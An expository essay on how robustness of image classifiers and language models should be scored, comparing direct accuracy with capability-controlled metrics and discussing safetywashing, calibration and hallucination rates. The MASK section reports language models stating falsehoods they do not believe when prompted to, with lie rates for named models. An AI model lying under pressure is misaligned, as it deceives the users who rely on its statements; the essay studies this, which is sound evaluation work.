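Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, cite effective robustness as a reason to use strong baselines from clean performance, and they use such a baseline for individual images. They wanted to predict which pictures a classifier would get wrong after the pictures were displayed on a screen and photographed again. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the pictures it got right and ranked them by its average confidence in the right answer on corrupted copies. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth of the pictures contained 67% of the later failures. When they ranked the pictures by the classifier's confidence on the clean originals instead, the riskiest fifth contained 58%, so the corrupted copies added 9 percentage points, much less than the 67% alone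 might suggest.

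## The case for scoring accuracy under corruption directly

People who rely on an image classifier are affected by all its mistakes, including those it would also have made on clean images. This is the main reason to score accuracy on corrupted images without adjusting for clean accuracy.

### Expected accuracy in use

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the pictures a system receives are corrupted and the rest are clean. Its expected accuracy is

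$$(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{acc}_1+p\cdot\mathrm{acc}_2,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on clean pictures and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on corrupted ones. Now take the two hypothetical models that Taori and colleagues compare, one with accuracies of 80% and 75% and the other with 90% and 76%. The second model's lead, in percentage points, is

$$10(1-p)+1\cdot p=10-9p.$$

The second model's lead is 10 points if every picture is clean, 5.5 if half are corrupted and 1 if all of them are. So it makes fewer mistakes whatever the share of corrupted pictures, although Taori and colleagues call the first model more robust.

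The reply is that a test covers only the corruptions its designers chose, and models may meet worse ones in use. If accuracy falls in a straight line as corruption gets harsher, the two models would be equally accurate under corruption only 11% harsher than the test's. If harsher corruption doubled each model's drop, the first model's accuracy would fall to 70% and the second's to 62%. The size of the drop is therefore some evidence of how a model will perform in conditions the test doesn't cover.

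But even if the drops double, the first model is the better choice only if more than five ninths of all pictures are harshly corrupted, because the second keeps its 10-point lead on the clean ones. The doubling is also a guess, and someone worried about thick fog can usually measure accuracy in thick fog directly. ImageNet-C has five severities for this reason. The drop is most useful when nobody can run the harsher test.

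An average can hide a few severe failures, but a model's lowest accuracy in any setting would expose them just as well as drops from clean accuracy do. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) focuses on drops because of this problem with averages. It tests models that answer questions about pictures, using 133 settings that vary the kind and strength of image alteration. One of its scores is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.

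Predicting traffic is a real case where the drop misleads. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that predict how vehicles will move, holding back the riskiest traffic scenes for the test. It measured how often a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. For a model called AutoBot, this rate rose by 45% on the risky scenes, more than for any other model. But it was still only 3.2%, less than half the rate of the three other full-scale models. On this measure, a passenger should prefer AutoBot despite its larger relative decline.

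### Good scores for bad models

A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy when images are corrupted. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, warn that this affects their own metric. It divides accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy, so an untrained network would score a perfect 1. They therefore say they compare two networks' scores only after checking that the networks have similar clean accuracy.

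Their results show why the check matters. One of their training methods left a ResNet-50 with 69.4% clean accuracy, against 73.3% for the standard version. Both networks scored 0.78 under changes in brightness. Multiplying that score by each network's clean accuracy gives an accuracy on brightened pictures of about 54% for the first and 57% for the second.

The remedy makes the ratio safe only for comparing models with equal clean accuracy. Among those models, the ratio gives the same order as the direct metric, plain accuracy on corrupted images.

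The same problem arises with real networks, not only with random guessers. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with different amounts of random noise added to the training images. Their metric subtracts clean accuracy from accuracy on noisy test images and divides the result by clean accuracy. They made the test noise just weak enough that images from different classes could not become identical, so a classifier could in theory lose no accuracy.

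| Maximum training noise (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 59.3 | −35.4 |
| 0.07 | 88.6 | 88.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.106 | 86.1 | 88.2 | +2.5 |
| 0.15 | 82.0 | 84.2 | +2.7 |

The network in the last row has the best score, but the one trained with noise of 0.07 is about 7 points more accurate on clean images and 4 points more accurate on noisy ones. Siedel and colleagues explain the positive scores by suggesting that misclassified images tend to lie close to the boundary between classes, so a little noise can push them to the correct side. A network that misclassifies more clean images has more of these images for noise to correct.

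Effective robustness is less vulnerable to pure guessing, because the fitted trend also predicts almost no accuracy under shift for a model with almost no clean accuracy. But *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how clean and shifted accuracy move together, points out that a model can still rise above the trend by answering at random some of the time. This happens because mixing in random answers moves both accuracies along a straight line towards chance, while the trend is curved.

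The effect can be large. On the invented trend from earlier, which halves a model's odds of being right, an ordinary model with 90% clean accuracy gets 81.8% under the shift. If the model instead guesses at random among 1,000 labels half the time, its clean accuracy falls to about 45% and its accuracy under the shift to about 41%. The trend predicts only 29% under the shift for a model with 45% clean accuracy, so the model that guesses half the time has an effective robustness of +12 points.

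Taori and colleagues have an answer to this. They also require a gain in plain accuracy under shift, which rules out the sabotaged model because it loses 41 points. But that requirement measures accuracy under shift directly.

### Confounder or mediator

Taori and colleagues justify the adjustment by calling clean accuracy a confounder. Later papers repeat the idea, among them *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) and *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). The term comes from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, and may not apply here.

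A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose doctors give a new drug mainly to younger patients, who have fewer strokes anyway. Age is then a confounder, and a fair comparison must use patients of the same age. A mediator lies on the path from the cause to the outcome. If the drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would hide the drug's benefit.

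*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which one variable affects another directly, with a strength of 0.35, and also through a mediator. The two steps of the indirect path have strengths of 0.2 and 0.65, which multiply to 0.13. The total effect is 0.48, but an analyst who controls for the mediator will find only 0.35. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) calls such variables "bad controls" because controlling for them moves an estimate away from the effect the analyst wants to know.

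Suppose a training method raises accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. The trained network's clean accuracy is a result of the method, so it can't have influenced the choice of method. If the method helps with corrupted images partly by improving general recognition, subtracting clean accuracy removes part of the method's real effect.

AugMix raises accuracy by 9.2 points on corrupted images and 1.4 points on clean ones. Going from ResNet-50 to the deeper ResNet-152 adds 2.8 points on corrupted images for each point on clean ones. At that rate, which is very rough because it is based on only two networks, about 4 of AugMix's 9.2 points came from higher clean accuracy. A user benefits from all 9.2 points, regardless of how many came from clean accuracy.

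A method probably changes the features a network learns to recognise, and those features determine both its clean accuracy and its accuracy under corruption. Clean accuracy is then a consequence of the mediator rather than the mediator itself, but controlling for it can still bias the comparison. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) lists controlling for either one as a form of over-control bias, and advises more generally that adjusting for anything that comes after the treatment is "almost always a bad idea".

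Comparisons of methods across papers can still be confounded, because one laboratory may have applied its method to a stronger network than another did. The right control is then the quality of the starting network, and the simplest way to apply it is to train the same network with and without the method. Relative robustness applies this control by measuring how much the method raises that network's accuracy under shift.

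Robustness researchers seldom put the argument in causal terms. The closest published statement seems to be a footnote in *Accuracy on the Line*. The paper says the goal can naturally be defined as either performance on shifted data or the gap between clean and shifted performance. It calls raising clean accuracy "clearly a valid way to improve robustness" under the first definition, but says researchers who do this should compare their technique with the best existing ways of raising clean accuracy, such as new architectures and training schedules. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found several different relationships between clean and shifted accuracy, but still calls maximising clean accuracy a good strategy for maximising shifted accuracy.

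Defenders of controlled metrics can accept all this and still want the direct effect. If a method helps only by raising general accuracy, a bigger network might work as well, and a researcher looking for something new would want to know that. The direct effect, which is the 5 points in the AugMix example, is reasonable to ask about, but it doesn't measure how much the method helps overall. It is also hard to isolate if something else, such as training data, influences both scores, a problem the textbook calls confounded mediator bias.

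More test results won't settle which question a robustness metric should answer. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, describes an analyst who mistakes a mediator for a confounder and estimates an effect of zero, with a narrow margin of error, when the true effect is 10. Nothing in the data reveals the mistake. Similarly, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 very closely, but that doesn't establish that we should subtract the prediction.

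### Simplicity and comparability

Direct scores are also easy to calculate and to compare, since they don't depend on a baseline fitted to many other models.

Researchers have mostly chosen the simple option of scoring accuracy directly. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) examined 53 studies, 38 of them on image classification. Among these, 28 used ordinary accuracy, seven used mCE and two used the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) calls mean accuracy "the conventional robustness metric".

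The same review shows that studies can share a metric without sharing a concept of robustness. Drenkow and colleagues found formal definitions of robustness "largely absent" from the 53 studies. Most of the studies assumed only that a model shouldn't do worse on altered pictures. These partial definitions leave open, among other questions, how much a model's clean accuracy should affect how its robustness is judged. Drenkow and colleagues lean towards controlling for accuracy, describing robustness as a relative measure of performance, but they don't propose a formula.

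Scores from different studies are also less comparable than they look. In 18 of the studies, the networks had trained on corrupted images, and in ten of those the training corruptions appeared to match the test corruptions. Many studies built their own test sets. Two papers can therefore both report "accuracy under noise" but measure different things. Drenkow and colleagues also call AlexNet an essentially arbitrary reference and object that the standard scores weight all conditions equally, even though some are far more common than others. They suggest estimating how often each condition occurs, for instance from the data that cameras store with each picture. One could then use these frequencies to calculate a particular system's expected accuracy.

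The review gets even simple formulas wrong. It writes mCE as a plain sum of ratios over all corruption types and severities, which would give AlexNet a score of 75 instead of 100%. It also multiplies the baseline by clean accuracy in the formula for effective robustness, but the baseline is a function of clean accuracy.

Researchers have since defined robustness in still more ways. *BRUCE* (2026), which tests models on scientific images, measures the loss of accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. It adds separate terms for changes in how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and in how varied its answers are. If a paper reports accuracy under corruption alongside clean accuracy, readers can calculate most of the other scores themselves.

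### Reporting two numbers

If each kind of score leaves something out, papers can report both. *Accuracy on the Line* recommends reporting clean and shifted accuracy, ideally on a scatter plot with other models. For programs that make forecasts from sensor readings, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) reports the error with working sensors, the error under the worst fault, and the worst degradation. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), which studies models that learn from few examples, reports accuracy under shift along with effective and relative robustness. It found that training techniques often failed to improve effective and relative robustness at the same time.

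Navarro and colleagues turned the idea into a pair of scores. Quality compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor that sees neither the map nor the other road users. Stability compares the model's errors with its own errors when nobody has shifted the data. They wanted both because a weak predictor may degrade little "simply because it had little to lose". Averaging their published scores over three kinds of shift gives these results (higher is better):

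| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other, and the random-guesser problem also occurs in a trained model. The naive predictor is the most stable of all, but on the risky traffic scenes, its best guess at where a vehicle would end up was off by 11.3 metres on average, compared with 2.4 metres for Wayformer.

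In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), the model ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance on corrupted medical images, while ZACH-ViT kept 92%. But ABMIL had lower clean performance on most datasets, and ZACH-ViT ranked first on the corrupted images. The paper concludes that no single number fully captures robustness.

Reporting two numbers doesn't remove the disagreement, because someone has to choose which two. In the earlier example, one model had 80% clean accuracy and 75% corrupted accuracy, and the other had 90% and 76%. The second model is better on both measures if a table lists clean and corrupted accuracy, but each model is better on one if the table lists corrupted accuracy and the drop. Both tables contain the same information, but the choice looks like a trade-off only in the second. Raw accuracies seem the better default, since readers can calculate the drop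 or the ratio from them but can't recover an accuracy from the drop alone.

### People as the reference

Another proposal is to use human performance as the baseline, instead of AlexNet or the trend among existing models. Drenkow and colleagues mention it as one way to decide what to expect of a model, along with reference models and the needs of a particular application. A human baseline would help with very heavy corruption, where a picture may be unrecognisable to anyone and we learn little about the classifier from a wrong answer.

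Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected answers from 7,718 online participants on 14 types of corruption. ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five fixed settings, but the same setting can affect pictures differently. For example, brightening may make the object in a dark photograph easier to see but wash out a pale one. Shen and colleagues therefore estimated how much visual information each altered picture had lost, on a scale from 0 (the original) to 1 (nothing left). They then plotted accuracy against lost information, with one curve for people and one for each model.

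From these curves they calculate two scores. Let $A^h$ and $A^m$ be the areas under the human and the model curve, $A^{h>m}$ the area by which people lead where they are ahead, and $A^{m>h}$ the area by which the model leads where it is ahead. Then

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h},\qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}.$$

The first score measures how close a model comes to people, and the second how far it surpasses them.

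The Corruption Error could use human error rates instead of AlexNet's, but it would then combine the levels of corruption where people do better with those where the model does better. Suppose people get 90% right on the lighter half of the scale and 40% on the heavier half, while a model gets 80% and 50%. Both average 65%, so the model's Corruption Error would be 100% and the two would look equal. The HMRI of 0.92 and the MRSI of 0.08 show that each is more accurate on part of the scale.

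Neither score subtracts the model's clean accuracy, so both are direct metrics. A random guesser gets an HMRI close to zero. Once a model matches people at a given level of corruption, further gains in general accuracy don't raise its HMRI at that level.

Human performance can equally support a metric that controls for accuracy. The expected gap between clean and shifted accuracy is then the gap people show, which is about zero for ImageNetV2. It would be larger for blur or noise, since people also make more mistakes when they can't see properly.

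A human reference costs far more to collect than a list of AlexNet's errors, and it has to be measured again for new corruptions. Shen and colleagues' scale also works only for changes to pixels, not for rotations or other geometric changes. It is also unclear how long people will remain a demanding standard. In 2024 Shen and colleagues found no model that matched people across the whole range of corruption, and only a few that slightly beat them at particular levels. By 2025 the best models had caught up with people on Li and colleagues' artificial distortions.

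## The case for benchmarks that do not rise with general capability

A researcher can calculate a direct metric and a controlled one from the same test results, so leaving out the control takes no effort. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) conclude that controls that depend on good practice won't last. They want benchmarks designed to keep general ability out of the score. The paper's last author, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote the 2019 paper that proposed Relative mCE.

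Ren and colleagues write about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. Larger models trained on more data do better on many tests, including some with names like "truthfulness" or "robustness". They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. It needn't be deliberate. People tend to label whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, companies want good publicity, and grant applicants describe their work in terms that funders like.

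As evidence that norms are weak, they cite corruption research, where they say later work moved away from controlled metrics (a later section checks this). They also give an example from language models. The BBQ test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. For comparison, it also includes questions that do contain the answer. Google DeepMind reported its Gemma models' scores on these comparison questions as a safety result, although the questions mostly measure reading comprehension.

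The norm of comparing methods on the same model does sometimes hold. Ren and colleagues mention that people commonly follow it in research on detecting inputs unlike the training data. But they predict that such norms break once a metric becomes popular, because the easiest way to improve the score is then to use a better model.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues measure how closely scores on each benchmark follow general capability. They start with $m$ language models and $b$ ordinary capability tests, such as exam questions and school mathematics problems. The scores form a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. They rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test dominates because of its units.

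They then find the matrix's first principal component, $PC_1$. This is a set of weights, one per test, chosen so that the weighted sums spread the models out as much as possible. The weighted sum is the model's capabilities score:

$$\text{Capabilities Score}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i.$$

For 26 chat models and 12 tests, this single number captures 70.8% of the variation in the table. The scores run from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

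Finally, they run the same models on a safety benchmark, flip its scale if necessary so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. Spearman's method uses only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety, and there are no ties, then

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ models. The result is the capabilities correlation. It is 100% if the two orders are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

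For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had high correlations, and the results didn't follow the names of the research fields:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
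| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, comparison questions | Questions that contain the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around a model's safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

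Ren and colleagues also list common arguments for and against working on each field, and find that these arguments are poor predictors of the correlations. They therefore want every new safety benchmark to come with a measured correlation with general capability.

Their results include a comparison similar to the case of corrupted images. AdvGLUE takes questions from an older language test, GLUE, and adds typos, swapped words and irrelevant sentences chosen to mislead a model. Its capabilities correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the unaltered questions. The changes made the test harder, but scores still depended largely on general ability. A later version with stronger attacks has a correlation of 45.8%.

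### The vision results

For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy alone as the capabilities score, so a benchmark's capabilities correlation is its rank correlation with clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues examine a similar relationship by fitting a line. Because ranks don't reflect the shape of the trend, Ren and colleagues don't need a logit scale or two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

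Ren and colleagues report two such correlations for robustness. The first is 97.9%, for ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. The second is −41.8%, for accuracy under projected gradient descent, an attack that uses the network's own gradients to find a damaging change, here limited to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. They conclude that fixed sets of difficult pictures are more open to safetywashing than attacks computed afresh for each model.

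That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the two numbers come from different sets of models. For ImageNet-A, the appendix lists 63 "standard" models, which here means only that they were not adversarially trained. Several used robustness techniques such as AugMix, and others were trained on much larger image collections. For the gradient attack, it lists 64 models, and all but one were adversarially trained.

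Moreover, 51 of those 63 adversarially trained models use the same four architectures, trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy and raises resistance to attack, so we would expect a negative correlation in this group. That correlation is weak evidence about what happens when a laboratory trains a larger network and changes nothing else. It would be fairer to run both tests on the same models, although ordinary networks get so few pictures right under an attack of this size that there might be little to correlate.

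Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a correlation for ImageNet-C. A rough one can be worked out from the eleven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, by ranking them on clean error and on each corruption metric:

| Networks included | Clean error and mCE | Clean error and Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 97% | 69% |
| Without AlexNet | 97% | 85% |
| Without the DenseNets and ResNeXts | 93% | −11% |

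The mCE follows clean accuracy about as closely as ImageNet-A does, so Ren and colleagues' worry fully applies to it. Relative mCE subtracts clean error, but across all eleven networks its correlation with clean accuracy is still 69%, about the same as between two typical capability tests. The link remains because the DenseNets and ResNeXts were more accurate than the older networks on clean images and also lost less accuracy under corruption.

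Controlling for clean accuracy is therefore different from being uncorrelated with it. Effective robustness comes closest to having both properties, because distances from a fitted line have almost no linear relation to clean accuracy, at least among the models used to fit the line. But researchers still have to choose to calculate it, and Ren and colleagues distrust voluntary steps of this kind.

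### Calibration as a model case

Their example of a metric with the control built in comes from calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when it gives a label with 70% confidence.

Researchers commonly score calibration in two ways. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error compares stated confidence with actual accuracy at each level of confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which count as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower is better for both.

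The Brier score combines two quantities. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its label, let $Z$ be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_c$ be the share of right labels among those with confidence $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-Z)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

This holds because, at a given confidence level, $Z$ varies around its average $p_c$ with variance $p_c(1-p_c)$, while the stated confidence differs from that average by a fixed amount. (Ren and colleagues define the Brier score over all classes, but their decomposition is for this simpler version.) The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, even if the model's confidence matches its accuracy no better than before.

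Take two invented classifiers, each of which always states the same confidence:

| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10% |

The classifier with 90% accuracy assigns 100% confidence to every prediction, including the one in ten it gets wrong, and still gets the better Brier score. A company could therefore report better "calibration" by making its models larger, even if they remained just as overconfident.

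Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 98.5% correlation with accuracy across vision models, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 15.2%. For chat models answering exam questions, the correlations were 95.5% and 20.1%. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they call it highly misleading for comparing different models and recommend RMS calibration error in both cases.

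The exact values of the low correlations deserve some caution. The main text gives 44 vision models for the calibration results, but the appendix lists 27. Even if those 27 models were independent, an estimate of 15% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −25% to 50%, and models from the same family aren't independent. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation for chat models was 47.9%, above Ren and colleagues' threshold for "low". Still, no Brier correlation in the appendix is below 83%, so the contrast between the two metrics is solid.

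### The forecaster who always states the base rate

Without the refinement term, a forecast can score perfectly and still not be useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The calibration error is zero because the announced chance matches how often it rains, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

A second forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of the days and a 10% chance on the rest. It rains on 84% of the "90%" days and 12% of the "10%" days, so it again rains on 30% of days overall.

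| Forecaster | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0% | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | 3.5% | 0.11 |

The second forecaster is clearly better and has the better Brier score, but the useless one has the better RMS calibration error. Similarly, a classifier that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1% for every picture is perfectly calibrated, because the validation set has the same number of pictures of each class. Like the program that always answers "goldfish" and gets a perfect Relative mCE, it gets a perfect score without being able to tell one picture from another.

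Since everyone measures accuracy anyway, a calibration metric can reasonably leave it out, provided people read the two numbers together. Nobody who did so would deploy the 0.1% classifier. But Ren and colleagues doubt that people keep to such habits. Their design stops a company from passing off accuracy as calibration, but a reader who looks only at the calibration error can still pick a bad model.

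### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to honesty in language models. (Ren and Hendrycks worked on both papers.) Developers often test honesty by asking factual questions and counting right answers, so a model that knows more looks more honest. MASK measures honesty by comparing what a model states with what it believes, and measures accuracy separately by comparing what it believes with the truth. If a model states something false that it believes, it is rated honest but inaccurate.

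Each of the 1,500 examples is about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. Neutral prompts then ask about the same fact three times, with two indirect questions added if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program checks whether the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief. Human labels for 150 examples agreed with this procedure 86.4% of the time.

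Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with the honesty score, which is the share of examples without a lie. So more knowledge doesn't automatically raise the score. But the model that lied least was one of the smallest:

| Model | Accuracy | Lies | Honest statements | Lies as a share of lies and honest statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
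| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.1% | 13.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 36% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 63.0% | 14.2% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B lied the least of all the models tested, but it also made the fewest honest statements. In most examples it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict, and the honesty score counts both as not lying.

Ren and colleagues anticipated this and recalculated the results without the examples where a model had no belief, which weakened the negative correlation between honesty and computing power. Under a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. There is good evidence that larger models weren't more honest, but much weaker evidence that they were less honest.

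One of MASK's six kinds of prompt mostly avoids the problem. It gives the model the relevant facts privately and then encourages it to tell the user something else. Because every model is given the facts, evaluators don't need to ask what it believes, and ignorance can't explain a false answer.

A corruption benchmark on the same principle would compare a classifier's answer on a corrupted picture with its own answer on the clean one, whether or not either is correct. ImageNet-P does something similar with nearly identical frames. Yet ResNet-50, which is much more accurate than AlexNet, also changes its answer much less often. Comparing a model with itself doesn't guarantee that the score will stay flat as models improve, so someone has to measure the score's correlation with capability.

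### Hallucination rates

The same choice between metrics arises in tests of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, objected that grading with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. Its own test, AA-Omniscience, therefore records whether a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

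$$h=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate $h$ is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The formula doesn't count correct answers. If a model's accuracy is $a$, it answers $(1-a)\,h$ of all questions wrongly, so a very accurate model can have a high $h$ but give few wrong answers.

Low hallucination rates occur among both strong and weak models, which is what Ren and colleagues would want from a metric that doesn't reward general capability. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. The two most accurate models have high rates. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy. Claude Fable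 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It must therefore get about 12% wrong, which is roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

Someone who reads the rate as the number of falsehoods to expect will be misled, however. Here are two invented models, each answering 100 questions:

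| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 20% |

Model A has three times the hallucination rate of model B but gives fewer wrong answers. It is wrong in 13% of the answers it gives (12 of 92), compared with 32% for model B (14 of 44). Model B is better at admitting when it doesn't know the answer. A user who wants to avoid false statements should choose A, while a researcher studying whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge has reason to be more interested in B.

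The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 24 wrong, and declines 36. Its rate is 24/60, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 24/40, or 60%, even though it makes no new false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so its hallucination rate would be zero.

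Still, the hallucination rate captures what accuracy misses. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but, as The Decoder reported, had the same hallucination rate of 88%. Accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy.

The firm's main metric for the test has nonetheless been an index that combines knowledge and guessing, as the net score does. Claude Fable 5.2 comes first on the net score, even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. People can still rank models by a metric that includes capability, even when one that ignores it has been published.

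### What the correlation depends on

A capabilities correlation depends on which models are used to calculate it. With the eleven ImageNet networks, the correlation for Relative mCE ranges from −11% to 85% depending on which networks are included. Ren and colleagues' own results also differ between chat models and base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation is 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models.

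A benchmark's correlation with general capability can also change over time. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text, but still larger models did better, and the benchmark became one of the most capability-driven in the study. A control built into a benchmark can therefore stop working, just as a norm can. Ren and colleagues accept this and recommend reassessing benchmarks regularly as training methods change.

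A rank correlation also leaves out the size of the effect. If five models score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, but nobody would advertise a gain of 0.4 points. For a straight-line fit, the slope is

$$b=r\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x},$$

where $r$ is the ordinary linear correlation, $\sigma_y$ the spread of the benchmark scores and $\sigma_x$ the spread of capability. With $\sigma_x=1$, a benchmark with a correlation of 90% and a spread of 2 points yields 1.8 points per unit of capability. One with a correlation of only 35% but a spread of 20 points yields 7. The second would pass Ren and colleagues' 40% threshold, yet on average a laboratory would gain more on it just by training a better model.

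Ren and colleagues say that a benchmark is usable for safetywashing if its correlation and slope are both high, but they set a threshold only for the correlation and report slopes for just a few benchmarks. If the worry is that companies will advertise gains that came only from general capability, the slope seems at least as important as the correlation.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with general capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation can be just as uninformative. WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, gives higher safety scores to models that know less, and its correlation for biology is −87.5%. The researchers consider the test not vulnerable to safetywashing because a larger model won't improve that score, but an incompetent model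 does very well on it.

### Whether a correlated benchmark is worth keeping

Researchers also shouldn't dismiss a benchmark because it correlates highly with general capability. A self-driving car that misreads a sign in fog is dangerous whether or not its errors in fog follow its errors in sunshine. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, researchers should work instead on problems that greater capability won't solve.

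Progress on ImageNet-C partly supports this case. Much of the low mCE of the vision model in *DINOv3* comes from scale and a huge collection of images, with no method aimed at the benchmark's 15 corruptions. But we can't tell from a strong trend how soon models will be good enough for a given use, and targeted work can still help. AugMix, for example, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by much more than its small gain in clean accuracy would predict.

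Like Taori and colleagues, Ren and colleagues want to separate robustness from general progress, but they consider a correlation of 97% a defect in the benchmark. Taori and colleagues need a correlation that high, because the tighter the trend among ordinary models, the more confidently they can say that a model above the line is unusual. On a benchmark with no correlation, effective robustness would be little more than raw accuracy minus a constant.

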